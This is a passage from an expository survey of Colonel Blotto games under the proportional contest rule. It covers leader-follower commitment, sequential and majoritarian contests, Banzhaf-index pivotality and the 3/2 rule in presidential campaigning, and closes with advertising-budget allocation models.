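| All three | 24.1 | 70 | 0.118 | 0.10 | Skip the third |

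B spends 8.2 on the first battlefield and 1.8 on the second, for a payoff of 1.70. Spending in proportion to value would earn 1.57.

### When A leaves a battlefield empty

If A spends nothing on some battlefield, B has no best reply. Suppose there are two battlefields worth 1 each, A puts 10 on the first and nothing on the second, and B has 10 to spend. If B also spends nothing on the second, the players split it equally and B gets 1 in total. If B spends 0.1 there, B wins it and gets about 1.497 in total. Any smaller positive amount earns B slightly more, so B's payoff can approach 1.5 but never reach it.

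Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the player who replies wins any battlefield on which nobody spends. This doesn't affect their results, because they prove that a player whose rival will see the allocation never leaves a battlefield empty. On a contested battlefield, A's chance after B's best reply is √(a_j/v_j)·S/T. A square root rises infinitely steeply from zero, so the first tiny amount spent on an empty battlefield always gains A more than it would elsewhere.

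### Committing to an allocation first

Now suppose A must announce an allocation it cannot change, and B then replies. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with A as the leader and B as the follower. Liu and colleagues give the example of large firms in advertising auctions, online retail or cloud services that fix how they divide their budgets, while smaller competitors watch and respond.

Under winner-takes-all, a player with no more money than the rival loses by announcing a definite allocation. Under the proportional rule, moving first never makes A worse off, because A can always commit to an allocation from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and B's only best reply is then B's part of the same equilibrium. When the players agree on the values, moving first does not help A either, because B can guarantee Y/(X + Y) of the total value whatever A does, which leaves A with at most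 what A gets in the simultaneous game.

When the values differ, A can do better. In the example where A values two battlefields at 1 and 5 and B values them at 1 and 0.5, Liu and colleagues find these outcomes, with the payoffs from simultaneous play in brackets:

| Budgets | A commits | B replies | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.458 (2.161) | 1.079 (1.223) |
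| 2 and 1 | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.915 (4.889) | 0.657 (0.611) |

The best-reply formula explains the direction of these changes. If B's marginal return stays the same, one more small unit from A on battlefield j changes B's spending there by (b_j − a_j)/(2a_j) units. When A adds money to a battlefield, B therefore spends more there if B is outspending A, and less if A is outspending B.

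With a budget of 0.5, A is behind on both battlefields in the simultaneous game, and far behind on the first. As leader, A moves 0.11 units to the first battlefield, which it hardly values, and B responds by adding 0.22 units there. This leaves B with less for the second battlefield, which is worth 5 to A, and A's chance of winning it rises from 42 to 45 percent. B is worse off because A now competes harder for the first battlefield, which B prefers.

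With a budget of 2, A is far ahead on the second battlefield and slightly behind on the first. A moves money from the first to the second, and B spends a little less on the second. Both players gain, since A has withdrawn money from the first battlefield, which B cares about most.

The poorer player can also gain when the richer one moves first. In the case with budgets of 0.5 and 1, suppose that B leads instead. B's best commitment is 0.403 on the first battlefield and 0.597 on the second. The 0.403 is just enough to keep A off the first battlefield, so A puts everything on the second. A's payoff is 2.279 and B's is 1.272, both higher than in simultaneous play. The players would still disagree about the order, because each does better leading than following.

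### How to compute the leader's allocation

A's choice is difficult because B may skip some battlefields, and the formula for B's reply depends on which ones it skips. With n battlefields, B might contest any of 2^n − 1 sets. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of sets to consider to n by cutting battlefields into pieces and putting them back together.

Liu and colleagues first cut the battlefields into pieces that are all worth the same to B. As before, this changes no payoffs if the players spread their spending evenly over the pieces of each battlefield. A's chance of winning a contested piece then rises with the amount A puts on it. If A spent more on a piece it values less than on one it values more, it could swap the two amounts. B would swap its own two amounts in reply, and A would have the better chance on the piece it values more. In the best commitment, A therefore never spends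 less on a piece that it values more. Liu and colleagues also show that pieces of equal value to A should get equal amounts, so the pieces of each original battlefield fit back together.

A's spending per unit of B's value, a_j/v_Bj, therefore rises with the ratio q_j = v_Aj/v_Bj. B contests battlefields in descending order of v_Bj/a_j, which is ascending order of q_j. The contested set must then be the k battlefields with the lowest q_j, for some k from 1 to n. With 20 battlefields, A has 20 sets to consider instead of 1,048,575.

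For each of these sets, A's best allocation has two parts. On a battlefield that B skips, A spends exactly v_Bj/λ, where λ is B's common return on the contested battlefields. This is the least that keeps B away, and anything above it would earn more elsewhere. On a contested battlefield, A's amount has the form

a_j = v_Bj·(q_j − α)²/β²,

with the same two numbers α and β everywhere. The budget fixes β once α is known, so A only has to search over one number. A then compares the n candidates and takes the best.

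When B contests every battlefield, no search is necessary. A spends in proportion to

v_Bj·(q_j + c)²,

where c is the square root of the average of q_j², weighted by B's values. In the example, the ratios are 1 and 10, so c = √((1 × 1 + 0.5 × 100)/1.5) = 5.83. The two weights are 46.7 and 125.3, and A puts 27 percent of its budget on the first battlefield and 73 percent on the second. Budgets do not appear in this formula, which is why both commitments in the table have the same proportions.

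The formula comes from a simple piece of geometry. After B's reply, A's payoff is the product of two weighted sums of the √a_j, divided by X + Y. With a fixed budget, the list of √a_j has a fixed length when drawn as an arrow, and the product is largest when the arrow points halfway between the two lists of weights. A's payoff is then X/(X + Y) times the average of two numbers: V_A, the total of A's values, and

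√(V_B·(v_A1²/v_B1 + … + v_An²/v_Bn)),

where V_B is the total of B's values. In the example the two numbers are 6 and 8.75, with an average of 7.37. A gets a third of this with a budget of 0.5 and two thirds with a budget of 2.

Once A's budget exceeds about 2.8 times B's in this example, A does best by committing enough to the second battlefield that B spends nothing there. With budgets of 3 and 1, A commits 1 to the first battlefield and 2 to the second, and B puts its whole budget on the first. A gets 5.5 and B gets 0.5, compared with 5.30 and 0.43 in simultaneous play.

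Leading also removes the uncertainty in games with several equilibria. In the mirror-image game from the previous section, A values the battlefields at 1 and 10, B values them at 10 and 1, and both have 100 units. A's payoff in simultaneous play is 6.29, 9.18 or 10.21, depending on the equilibrium. As leader, A commits 56.7 units to the first battlefield and 43.3 to the second. B then leaves the second battlefield to A, so A gets 10.36 and B gets 6.38. Whoever moves first gets the larger payoff, so each player would want to lead.

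### When leading brings nothing

Liu and colleagues prove that the leader's best allocation is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game in only two cases. Either q_j is the same on every battlefield, so the players share the same values after rescaling, or q_j takes exactly two values and X/Y equals a particular number that depends on the valuations. If q_j takes three or more values, A always gains strictly from moving first.

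In the two-battlefield example, the critical budget ratio is about 1.69. At that ratio, A puts 27 percent of its budget on the first battlefield and 73 percent on the second, whether it moves first or both players move simultaneously. If A is poorer, it puts more than 73 percent on the second battlefield in simultaneous play and moves money to the first when leading. If A is richer, it puts less than 73 percent on the second in simultaneous play and moves money there when leading.

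### How much leading can bring

In simultaneous play, A gets at least X/(X + Y) of its total value, as the previous section showed. A leader can't get more than the total value, so moving first multiplies A's payoff by at most 1 + Y/X. Moving first can therefore at most double A's payoff when the budgets are equal, and can raise it by at most about 11 percent when A has nine times the follower's budget.

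A leader with a small budget can gain a lot by moving first. Suppose A has 1 unit and B has 100. A values two battlefields at 1 and 100, and B values them at 10,000 and 1. In simultaneous play, both spend most of their money on the second battlefield, because B can hold the first with very little, and A gets 1.00 out of a possible 101. As leader, A puts 0.495 on the first battlefield and 0.505 on the second. Even half a percent of the first battlefield is worth 50 to B, while the whole second battlefield is worth only 1, so B sends 99.5 of its 100 units to the first. A then wins half of the second battlefield and gets 50, which is 50 times its payoff in simultaneous play.

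If B valued the first battlefield at 40,400 instead, A could induce B to spend nothing on the second. A's payoff would be about 100 times its payoff from simultaneous play, close to the limit of 101. The same construction works for any budget ratio, so the gain can grow without limit as the leader's budget shrinks relative to the follower's.

Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their printed example does not support it. In that example, A values the two battlefields at v and 1, B values them at v² and 1, the budgets are v and 1, and v shrinks to zero. Their bound on A's payoff from simultaneous play holds only if B values the first battlefield at least as much as A does, but B values it less, since v² is smaller than v. Moving first raises A's payoff in this game by only about 2 percent as v approaches zero.

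### Battles one after another

The battlefields may also come up one at a time, like a series of regional elections. Before each battle, the players see who won the earlier ones and how much money everyone has left, then simultaneously choose how much to spend on the current battle. The usual solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even those nobody expects to reach.

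When battles are fought in sequence and players agree on the values and maximise the total value won, Anbarci and colleagues find an equilibrium in which every player spends, at each battle, a fraction of their remaining budget equal to that battle's share of the remaining value. With battlefields worth 5, 3 and 2 and budgets of 60 and 40, A spends half of the 60 on the first, three fifths of the remaining 30 on the second, and the last 12 on the third. Both players spend the same amounts as in the simultaneous game. The order of the battles and the number of players do not matter.

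The score doesn't affect spending because the objective is a sum, so whatever A has already won stays the same in every continuation. Only the remaining budgets and values matter. A also can't influence B's later spending, which under the rule depends only on B's own remaining budget. A therefore faces the same fixed amounts as in the simultaneous game and can't earn more against them by spending the 60 units differently.

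Anbarci and colleagues prove this by checking single deviations, which is enough for a subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose A spends 40 on the first battle instead of 30 and then returns to the rule. A wins the first battle with probability 40/60. Both players then have 20 units left, so A wins each later battle with probability one half. A's expected total is 3.33 + 2.5 = 5.83, instead of 6. Once the players return to the rule, the odds are the same in all later battles, so the rest of the game is equivalent to one large battlefield. At each stage, a player is therefore dividing a budget between two battlefields, and it is best to divide it in proportion to their values.

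Anbarci and colleagues also show that this equilibrium is unique for two players under the proportional rule. According to their 2022 preprint, the result still holds when outside shocks change the players' budgets during the game.

The existence result is stated for any sensitivity r, but it fails when r is high. With three equal battlefields, equal budgets and r above about 2.71, skipping one battle earns more than splitting the budget evenly, just as in simultaneous play.

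The result also depends on spent money not coming back. Anbarci and colleagues describe an earlier model by Sela and Erez, in which each unit spent may reduce the budget by less than one unit, as when an athlete recovers some strength between rounds. With battles of equal value, spending in that model never rises from one battle to the next, because a player who spends early can use the returned part again.

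### Winning a majority, one battle at a time

In a best-of-seven baseball series or a tennis match, the objective is instead to win more than half of the battles. The battles count equally, the contest ends as soon as one side has a majority, and only the overall winner gets anything. Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019) show in *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games* that each player spends the same amount on every battle that takes place, whatever the score.

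The exact rule is to divide the remaining money by the largest number of battles that could still be fought, including the current one. In a best-of-three contest with budgets of 60 and 40, A spends 20 and B spends 13⅓ on each battle. A wins each battle with probability 0.6 and the contest with probability 0.648. If one side wins the first two battles, which happens with probability 0.52, both players finish with a third of their money unspent.

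It is surprising that the score makes no difference, because each player has reasons both to save and to spend early. Klumpp and Konrad (2018) describe these incentives in an earlier working paper, *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*. The last possible battle, if it takes place, decides the contest, so players have a reason to save for it. But it may never take place, and any money saved for it would then be worthless.

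In the best-of-three example, the two incentives cancel exactly. The third battle takes place with probability 0.48, and its winner wins the contest. The first battle always takes place, and A's chance of winning the contest is 0.84 after winning it and 0.36 after losing it, a difference of 0.48. Winning the second battle rather than losing it raises that chance by 0.4 if A won the first and by 0.6 if A lost it. Weighted by the probabilities of those two cases, the average is also 0.48.

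This holds for any number of battles. Fighting the remaining battles after the contest is decided would not change the winner, so all of them can be treated as fought. A battle then changes the result only if the other battles, together with the score so far, leave both sides one win short. If each player divides their money equally among the remaining battles, this is equally likely for each battle. Shifting a little money from one battle to another therefore has no first-order effect on a player's chance of winning.

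Larger shifts always hurt A. Suppose A spends 30 on the first battle and 10 on the second, instead of 20 on each, while B keeps to 13⅓. A's chance of winning both falls from 0.36 to 0.30, and its chance of losing both rises from 0.16 to 0.18. The uneven split is worse for A whether A needs one more win or two. Klumpp and Konrad prove that this holds for any two consecutive battles, and they work backwards from the last battle to extend the result to the whole contest.

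Their proof covers every outcome rule of the form f(a)/(f(a) + g(b)) in which f and g rise with spending and have constant or diminishing returns. This includes sensitivities up to 1, and a head start that is the same in every battle. The even split is also the only equilibrium as long as both players have money left. Because the game is constant-sum, any other equilibrium strategy would have to be a best reply to an even split, and the only best reply to an even split is another even split.

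Klumpp and Konrad contrast this result with contests in which players can raise new money before each battle. In those, players spend heavily on the early battles, and the winner of the first is more likely to win the next because the loser is discouraged and spends less. With a fixed budget, losing a battle lowers a player's chance of winning the contest but not the chance of winning the next battle. Klumpp and Konrad also contrast their result with Sela and Erez's for players who maximise the number of battles won, where spending falls from battle to battle because money returns after each one. When no money returns, Anbarci and colleagues' theorem gives an even split for those players too, provided all battles have the same value.

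### Longer contests and the choice of a budget

Under the proportional rule, the number of battles does not change the chance of winning any one of them, because both players divide their budgets by the same number, but it does change the chance of winning the contest. If A has twice B's budget, A wins a single battle 67 percent of the time, a best-of-three contest 74 percent of the time and a best-of-seven contest 83 percent of the time. A's chance of winning the contest approaches 1 as the number of battles grows, so the richer player prefers a long contest and the poorer player a short one.

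This changes if the players have fixed advantages that do not come out of their budgets. Klumpp and Konrad give an example in which each player's spending in every battle counts as one unit more than it is. With many battles, players spend little on each compared with this extra unit, so the odds in each battle approach even. If A has 3 units and B has 1, A's chance of winning the contest falls towards one half as the number of battles grows. If A has 20 and B has 5, A's chance first rises to a peak of 87 percent with eleven battles and then falls.

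Klumpp and Konrad also let the players choose their budgets at a cost before the contest, as athletes do by training and candidates do by raising funds. With many battles and the proportional rule, the player with the slightly larger budget almost certainly wins, so choosing a budget resembles an all-pay auction. If the players are alike, each spends about as much on building a budget as the contest is worth to them on average, and together they use up nearly the whole prize.

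## Playing for a majority, as in election campaigns

A candidate for US president needs more than half of the 538 votes in the Electoral College, and extra votes don't help. All states except Maine and Nebraska give all their electoral votes to whoever wins the state. The candidates therefore play a Blotto game with the majority objective, with states as the battlefields. The previous section gave the solution for battles that count equally and are fought one after another. Here the battlefields differ in value and the players spend simultaneously.

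The game is constant-sum as long as no set of battlefields is worth exactly half of V, since one player's chance of a majority is then one minus the other's. The battlefields worth 5, 3 and 2 in the earlier examples break this condition, because a player who wins only the first ties with an opponent who wins the other two. Duffy and Matros note that risk aversion doesn't affect the equilibrium under this objective, because a player gets either the whole prize or nothing.

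### Pivotal battlefields

In Duffy and Matros's experiment, four battlefields are worth 35, 30, 25 and 10, so a majority requires more than 50. Any two of the three larger battlefields are enough, but one of them plus the smallest is not. The smallest battlefield therefore never affects who wins, although it is worth a tenth of the total.

A battlefield is pivotal, for given results on the others, if winning it gives a player the majority and losing it does not. The first battlefield is pivotal in four of the eight possible cases:

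| Others that A wins | Their value | Value with the first added | Is the first pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35 | No |
| 30 | 30 | 65 | Yes |
| 25 | 25 | 60 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | No |
| 30 and 25 | 55 | 90 | No |
| 30 and 10 | 40 | 75 | Yes |
| 25 and 10 | 35 | 70 | Yes |
| 30, 25 and 10 | 65 | 100 | No |

The second and third battlefields are also pivotal in four cases each, and the fourth in none. A battlefield's Banzhaf power index is the number of cases in which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of these numbers over all battlefields. Here the indices are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

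### Equal budgets

Lake (1979), in *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model*, found that candidates with equal budgets who want to maximise their chance of winning should spend in proportion to each battlefield's Banzhaf index. With 120 units each, they would spend 40, 40, 40 and 0 on the four battlefields, whereas the proportional allocation is 42, 36, 30 and 12. A player who used the proportional allocation against an opponent using the Banzhaf allocation would win a majority 45.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both used the Banzhaf allocation.

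If both players choose the same allocation, each battlefield is equally likely to go to either player, so all 2^(n − 1) combinations of results on the other battlefields are equally likely. The chance that battlefield j is pivotal is its count, the number of combinations in which it is pivotal, divided by 2^(n − 1). A small increase in a_j raises A's chance of winning j by 1/(4a_j) per unit, and A's chance of a majority rises by this rate times the chance that j is pivotal. The increase in A's chance of a majority per unit is the same on every battlefield only if a_j is proportional to j's count.

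Duffy and Matros give an example with five battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, where a majority requires 4. The large battlefield is pivotal when A wins one, two or three of the small ones, which happens in 14 of 16 cases. Each small battlefield is pivotal in only two cases, when A wins the large one and no other, or the other three small ones but not the large one. The total is 14 + 4 × 2 = 22, so each player spends 7/11 of the budget on the large battlefield and 1/11 on each small one. Under the total-value objective, the fractions would be 3/7 and 1/7.

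### Unequal budgets

If the budgets differ, dividing A's condition by B's shows once more that B's spending is the same multiple of A's on every battlefield. A therefore wins each battlefield with probability X/(X + Y), and the combinations are no longer equally likely. One in which A wins k of the other n − 1 battlefields has a probability proportional to X^k·Y^(n − 1 − k). Let K_j be the sum of these terms over all combinations in which battlefield j is pivotal. Duffy and Matros show that, if a pure equilibrium exists, A's spending is

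a_j = X·K_j/(K_1 + … + K_n),

and B spends the same fractions of Y. With equal budgets all the terms are the same size, and the formula reduces to the Banzhaf index.

In the five-battlefield example, K is 4X³Y + 6X²Y² + 4XY³ for the large battlefield and X³Y + XY³ for each small one. The large battlefield's share of each budget is

(2X² + 3XY + 2Y²)/(4X² + 3XY + 4Y²).

The large battlefield's share is 7/11, or 63.6 percent, with equal budgets, and 8/13, or 61.5 percent, if one player has twice the other's budget. It falls towards one half as the budgets move further apart. When one player is much poorer, a battlefield is most likely to be pivotal when that player has won exactly one of the others. This gives four cases in which the large battlefield is pivotal and one case for each small battlefield, so their shares approach 4/8 and 1/8 respectively.

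With four battlefields or fewer, Duffy and Matros show, the Banzhaf index still gives the right fractions whatever the budgets.

### Is the candidate an equilibrium?

These conditions identify only a candidate for equilibrium, an allocation at which a player gains nothing from very small shifts of money. Duffy and Matros state that this candidate is the unique equilibrium for three battlefields if neither budget is more than three times the other, and for four battlefields if neither is more than 11/9 times the other. In their proof, they find that a player's chance of winning has a single critical point, check that this point is a local maximum, and conclude that it is the global maximum.

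That inference is valid for a smooth function of one variable on an interval, but not for several variables. The only critical point of 3x·e^y − x³ − e^(3y), at x = 1 and y = 0, is a local maximum with the value 1, but the function equals 17 at x = −3 and y = 0. The proof also tests changes that the budget rules out, which makes the ranges narrower than necessary, and its matrix for four battlefields is wrong because the entries for pairs of smaller battlefields should be zero.

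The conclusion still holds, for any two budgets. If one of the three battlefields is worth more than the other two together, both players spend everything there. Otherwise any two battlefields make a majority, and the game is a best-of-three contest. As reported in the previous section, a player who can react to the score does best to split evenly against an opponent who splits evenly. An even split is therefore also best against that opponent for a player who must commit in advance.

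Four battlefields add one new case, in which a player wins a majority by taking either the largest battlefield and any one other, or all three smaller ones. Values of 2, 1, 1 and 1 are an example, and the index gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Suppose B spends 3 on the large battlefield and 1 on each small one. Whatever amount z A spends on the large battlefield, A does best to split the rest equally, with s on each small one. As A moves money from the large battlefield to the small ones, A's chance of a majority rises while s is below z/3 and falls afterwards. With any budget, A's best reply is therefore to spend in the ratio 3:1:1:1, and the same argument applies to B.

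With more battlefields, the candidate allocation can fail even if the budgets are equal. In one example, one battlefield is worth 6, seven are worth 1, and each player has 70 units. The large battlefield is pivotal in 126 cases and each small one in 2, so the index gives 63 units to the large one and 1 to each small one. If A plays this, B can put 21 units on the large battlefield and 7 on each small one. B then wins the large battlefield a quarter of the time, and almost certainly wins at least one small one, which completes the majority. When B loses the large one, B still wins all seven small ones with probability (7/8)^7, or 39 percent. B's chance of a majority is therefore about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.39 = 0.54.

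This game has no pure equilibrium. In a constant-sum game between interchangeable players, any pure equilibrium allocation must be a best reply to itself. The index allocation is the only one that a player cannot improve on with small shifts when the opponent uses the same allocation, but a larger shift does improve on it. Lake's abstract correctly claims only that spending by the index is "locally optimal". Duffy and Matros overstate the result as a unique Nash equilibrium for any number of battlefields.

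### Seats or a majority

In a legislative election, a party may try to maximise its expected number of seats or its chance of a majority. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, concludes that these two goals can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Parties in Snyder's model have no fixed budget and buy effort at a constant price. According to Robson, those that maximise expected seats put equal effort into every seat.

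The same contrast appears with fixed budgets when the parties have local advantages. Suppose two parties with equal budgets compete for three seats, and local advantages give party A a 70 percent chance of winning each of the first two and a 30 percent chance of winning the third. The three contests are equally close, so parties that maximise seats spend a third of their budget on each.

Parties that want a majority also consider how likely each seat is to decide the result. The first seat is decisive if the parties split the other two, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. For the third seat, the probability is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Both parties therefore spend about 37 percent of their budget on each of the two seats that lean towards A, the party that is ahead overall, and 27 percent on the one that leans towards B. A trailing party needs to win seats that lean towards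 the leader to reach a majority, so the leader defends them.

### The 3/2 rule

Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, apply the proportional rule to each uncommitted voter in a US state instead of to the state as a whole. If candidates A and B spend a_j and b_j in state j, each of its n_j uncommitted voters independently chooses A with probability a_j/(a_j + b_j), and the candidate who gets most of these votes wins all v_j of the state's electoral votes. Each candidate maximises their expected electoral votes.

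When the candidates spend the same amount in a state, a small increase in each voter's probability of choosing A raises A's chance of carrying the state by about √(2n_j/π) times as much. This factor grows with n_j because the vote share varies less in a larger electorate, so a small lead is more likely to decide the outcome. One more unit of money raises each voter's probability by 1/(4a_j), so the return on that unit is proportional to v_j·√n_j/a_j. In equilibrium, a_j must therefore be proportional to v_j·√n_j, or to v_j^(3/2) if electoral votes are proportional to the number of uncommitted voters.

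*Electing the President*, a textbook study guide, gives an example with three toss-up states that have 4, 9 and 25 voters, and as many electoral votes as voters. The rule divides money among them in the ratio 8 to 27 to 125, so the campaigns spend 2 units per voter in the smallest state and 5 in the largest. A candidate who only wanted to maximise the popular vote would spend the same amount per voter in every state. Brams and Davis calculate that in the actual Electoral College, voters in the largest states are up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest.

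If candidates maximize their chance of winning the election instead of their expected electoral votes, little changes at the level of the states. A state is pivotal if the electoral votes a candidate wins elsewhere fall short of a majority, but within a window as wide as the state's own number of electoral votes. When there are many states and none is very large, a state's chance of being pivotal is therefore nearly proportional to that number. Lake analyses this version and applies the Banzhaf index to individual voters, who must be pivotal in a state that is itself pivotal. Lake, too, concludes that candidates spend a disproportionate amount in large states.

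### Why the rule is unstable

When many independent voters decide a state, the outcome is very sensitive to spending. Near equal spending, a state with 10,000 uncommitted voters behaves like a battlefield with a sensitivity r of about 80. As an earlier section showed, when r is well above 2, a player usually does better by abandoning some battlefields.

Suppose there are 50 equal states of this size and both candidates spend equally in all of them, as the 3/2 rule prescribes. Each expects to carry 25. A candidate who gives up one state can spend 2 percent more than the rival in each of the other 49, and so has an 84 percent chance of carrying each, winning 41 on average. Giving up three states raises the average to nearly 47. Brams and Davis acknowledge that their rule is stable only against small deviations.

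Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis*, show that even this local stability requires almost identical budgets. If each state has about 10,000 uncommitted voters, the candidates' budgets can differ by at most 0.02 percent. They assume that neither candidate wins a tied state. Splitting tied states evenly would raise the limit to about 0.04 percent. By comparison, Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025), in *Understanding the Message(s)*, count $763 million of television and radio advertising for Kamala Harris and $655 million for Donald Trump in the 2024 campaign, a gap of 16 percent.

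Assuming fewer uncommitted voters makes the rule less unstable, but Colantoni and colleagues point out that the model then accounts less well for states that clearly lean towards one party.

Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that voters decide independently, which leaves almost no uncertainty about a state once one side outspends the other there. But news and mistakes move many voters at once. Gordon and Hartmann (2016), in *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, give each media market a random shock that all its voters share and that the candidates cannot foresee. Grofman, Lindner and Owen similarly object that the Banzhaf index ignores differences between states and correlations within them.

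### What campaigns do

Brams and Davis found that their rule explained quite well how much time candidates spent in each state in the elections of 1960 to 1972. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, attribute much of this fit to competitiveness, since large states tended to have closer races and candidates go where the race is close. After controlling for closeness, they still found some bias towards large states in 1960 and 1968, the two competitive elections. They attribute this bias to candidates skipping some states and revising their plans during the campaign.

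In *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, Bartels (1985) modeled each kind of spending in a state as proportional to a power of the state's electoral votes, and estimated the exponent from internal records of Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign. An exponent of 1 means spending in proportion to electoral votes. The 3/2 rule predicts an exponent of 1.5, and Bartels estimated that the Banzhaf model predicts 1.72.

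| Resource | Exponent | With controls for competitiveness and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign trips | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Television and radio advertising | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Money for state organisations | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| State-level staff | 1.13 | 0.99 |

Bartels argues that headquarters used trips and advertising to win votes, but gave state organisations money and staff partly to keep local supporters happy. The controls lower the first two exponents enough that the data no longer favour the Banzhaf model over the 3/2 rule.

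Later work drops the assumption of equal odds everywhere. Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, estimates a model of candidates who maximise their probability of winning, and finds a correlation of 0.9 between the model's equilibrium visits and the actual ones in both 2000 and 2004. According to Strömberg (2024), in *The Electoral College*, candidates in the model visit states that are likely to be decisive in the College and have a close vote at the same time. The model thus uses the idea of a pivotal battlefield, but with probabilities from a forecast instead of equal odds.

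Inequality in visits per voter more than doubled between 1976 and 2020. California and New York received 12 and 10 percent of the candidates' visits in 1976 and none in 2020. Strömberg attributes the rise in inequality to states moving further from an even split and to better polls, which let campaigns identify earlier the states they can ignore. The extra electoral votes of small states contribute very little to the inequality, which would be almost unchanged if electoral votes were proportional to the number of voters.

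Gordon and Hartmann use advertising data from the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections to estimate how candidates would advertise if the national popular vote decided the winner. Advertising would reach every state and vary much less between markets. Total spending would rise by 13 percent in the very close election of 2000 but fall by 54 percent in 2004, when the national margin was wider. The estimates are based on the assumption that candidates already spend optimally, so they do not test whether candidates do.

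In 2024, the candidates held 94 percent of their events in seven states and none in 32 (Otis 2024, *Presidential campaign events in 2024*). The table compares how events and advertising were divided among those seven states with the divisions under the two rules. The event data come from *19 States Received 0 Visits and 9 More States Received Just 1*, by National Popular Vote, a group that campaigns to change the electoral system. The advertising figures come from AdImpact's *Cycle in Review 2023-2024* (2024) and combine both sides' spending from 22 July to Election Day. All columns except the electoral votes are percentages of the seven-state total.

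| State | Electoral votes | Events | Advertising | In proportion to electoral votes | 3/2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 25 | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| Georgia | 16 | 11 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Michigan | 15 | 18 | 19 | 16 | 17 |
| Arizona | 11 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Nevada | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Fitting Bartels's formula to these seven states gives an exponent of 1.0 for events and 1.1 for advertising. The standard errors are about 0.3, so seven states are too few to distinguish the proportional rule from the 3/2 rule. PBS's *Trump holds final campaign rally in Michigan before voting begins Tuesday* (2024) lists the Associated Press's count of visits since March, which gives an exponent of only 0.7. Both rules predict too much campaigning in Georgia and too little in Pennsylvania and Michigan. Neither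 explains why the other 43 states got so little, because both treat every state as evenly balanced before the campaign begins.

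## Advertising budgets, auctions and shared computing

A firm that advertises in several markets faces much the same problem as a presidential campaign, except that it has no majority to reach. Winning a third of a town's customers brings in a third of the town's sales, so the total-value objective fits. The budget is the firm's advertising money for the season, the battlefields are the markets, and the proportional rule sets each firm's share of sales in each market.

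### Friedman's models

A firm like M&M's Candies, where Friedman worked, can divide its advertising budget by area, with sales regions as the battlefields, or by medium, with audiences such as television viewers and newspaper readers as the battlefields. Friedman's 1958 paper contains several models because the best division depends on how advertising affects sales, and each model has to make an assumption about this.

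In the proportional model, each region buys a fixed amount, and two firms split those sales in proportion to their advertising there. If both firms earn the same on each sale, they agree on the regions' values, and Friedman's theorem applies. In equilibrium, a region with a fifth of total sales gets a fifth of each firm's advertising budget.

This model assumes that advertising moves customers between the two firms but never attracts new ones. It also ignores habit, price and past advertising, so a firm that skips one season in a region loses all its sales there to a rival that spends anything at all. The model also implies that advertising has a strong effect on sales. If two firms spend equally in a region and one raises its advertising by 10 percent, its share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, which is nearly 5 percent more sales.

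Uchiyama (1966), in *販売力を考慮したときの広告費の最適配分* ("The optimal allocation of advertising expenditure in view of selling power"), adds each brand's strength in the shops. A brand's selling power in a market is the chance that a shopper sees it, measured as its share of the shelf space multiplied by the fraction of shops that stock it. Scale the two brands' selling powers so that they add up to 1, and let g be A's. A's share of the market's sales is then

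g·a_j/(g·a_j + (1 − g)·b_j).

This is the proportional rule with a head start of g/(1 − g) for A, so Uchiyama solved a special case of Robson's model 39 years before Robson. With equal budgets, both firms spend in proportion to the market's size times g·(1 − g). Suppose two markets are the same size, the brands have equal selling power in the first, and one brand has 80 percent of the selling power in the second. Each firm then puts 61 percent of its budget into the first market and 39 percent into the second. Uchiyama writes that advertisers had long divided their budgets this way from experience, but gives no figures.

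### Market-share models

Robson credits Friedman with the first analysis of games in which firms advertise to attract market share. Marketing researchers adopted the approach, but economists studying lobbying mostly overlooked it and took up the same ratio much later, through Gordon Tullock's 1980 work.

The marketing models usually divide a market in proportion to the firms' attraction, which depends on advertising but need not equal it. Monahan (1987), in *The Structure of Equilibria in Market Share Attraction Models*, studies how two firms' allocations in a constant-sum game depend on profit margins, on the relative effectiveness of their effort, and on how strongly attraction responds to effort. In the terms used here, the profit margin is part of v_j, relative effectiveness is a head start, and the responsiveness of attraction is the sensitivity r. Schuur, Badur and Sencer (2021) continue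 this line of work in *An explicit Nash equilibrium for a market share attraction game*, and Robson recommends Cooper's *Market-Share Models* (1993) as a summary of the earlier literature.

In *The I Days of Christmas* (1968), the battlefields are the days before Christmas, and two firms divide their advertising budgets over them. Sales generally rise as the holiday approaches, which favours late advertising, but early advertising can affect sales for longer. Friedman's theorem does not cover this case, because spending on one day changes the results on others. In the paper's equilibrium, as in Friedman's, both firms still divide their budgets in the same proportions.

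*Mathematical Models for Economic and Political Advertising Campaigns* (1977) uses game theory to solve four problems for two competitors: how large an advertising budget should be, how to divide it over markets, how to divide a political campaign's money to win the most votes, and how to spread that money over time. The paper also tests its basic model on data from election campaigns and reports a very high correlation between predicted and actual behaviour. *Strategic Implications of Market Share Attraction Models* (1985) works out firms' equilibrium behaviour in an attraction model and finds it consistent with earlier empirical research in marketing and business policy.

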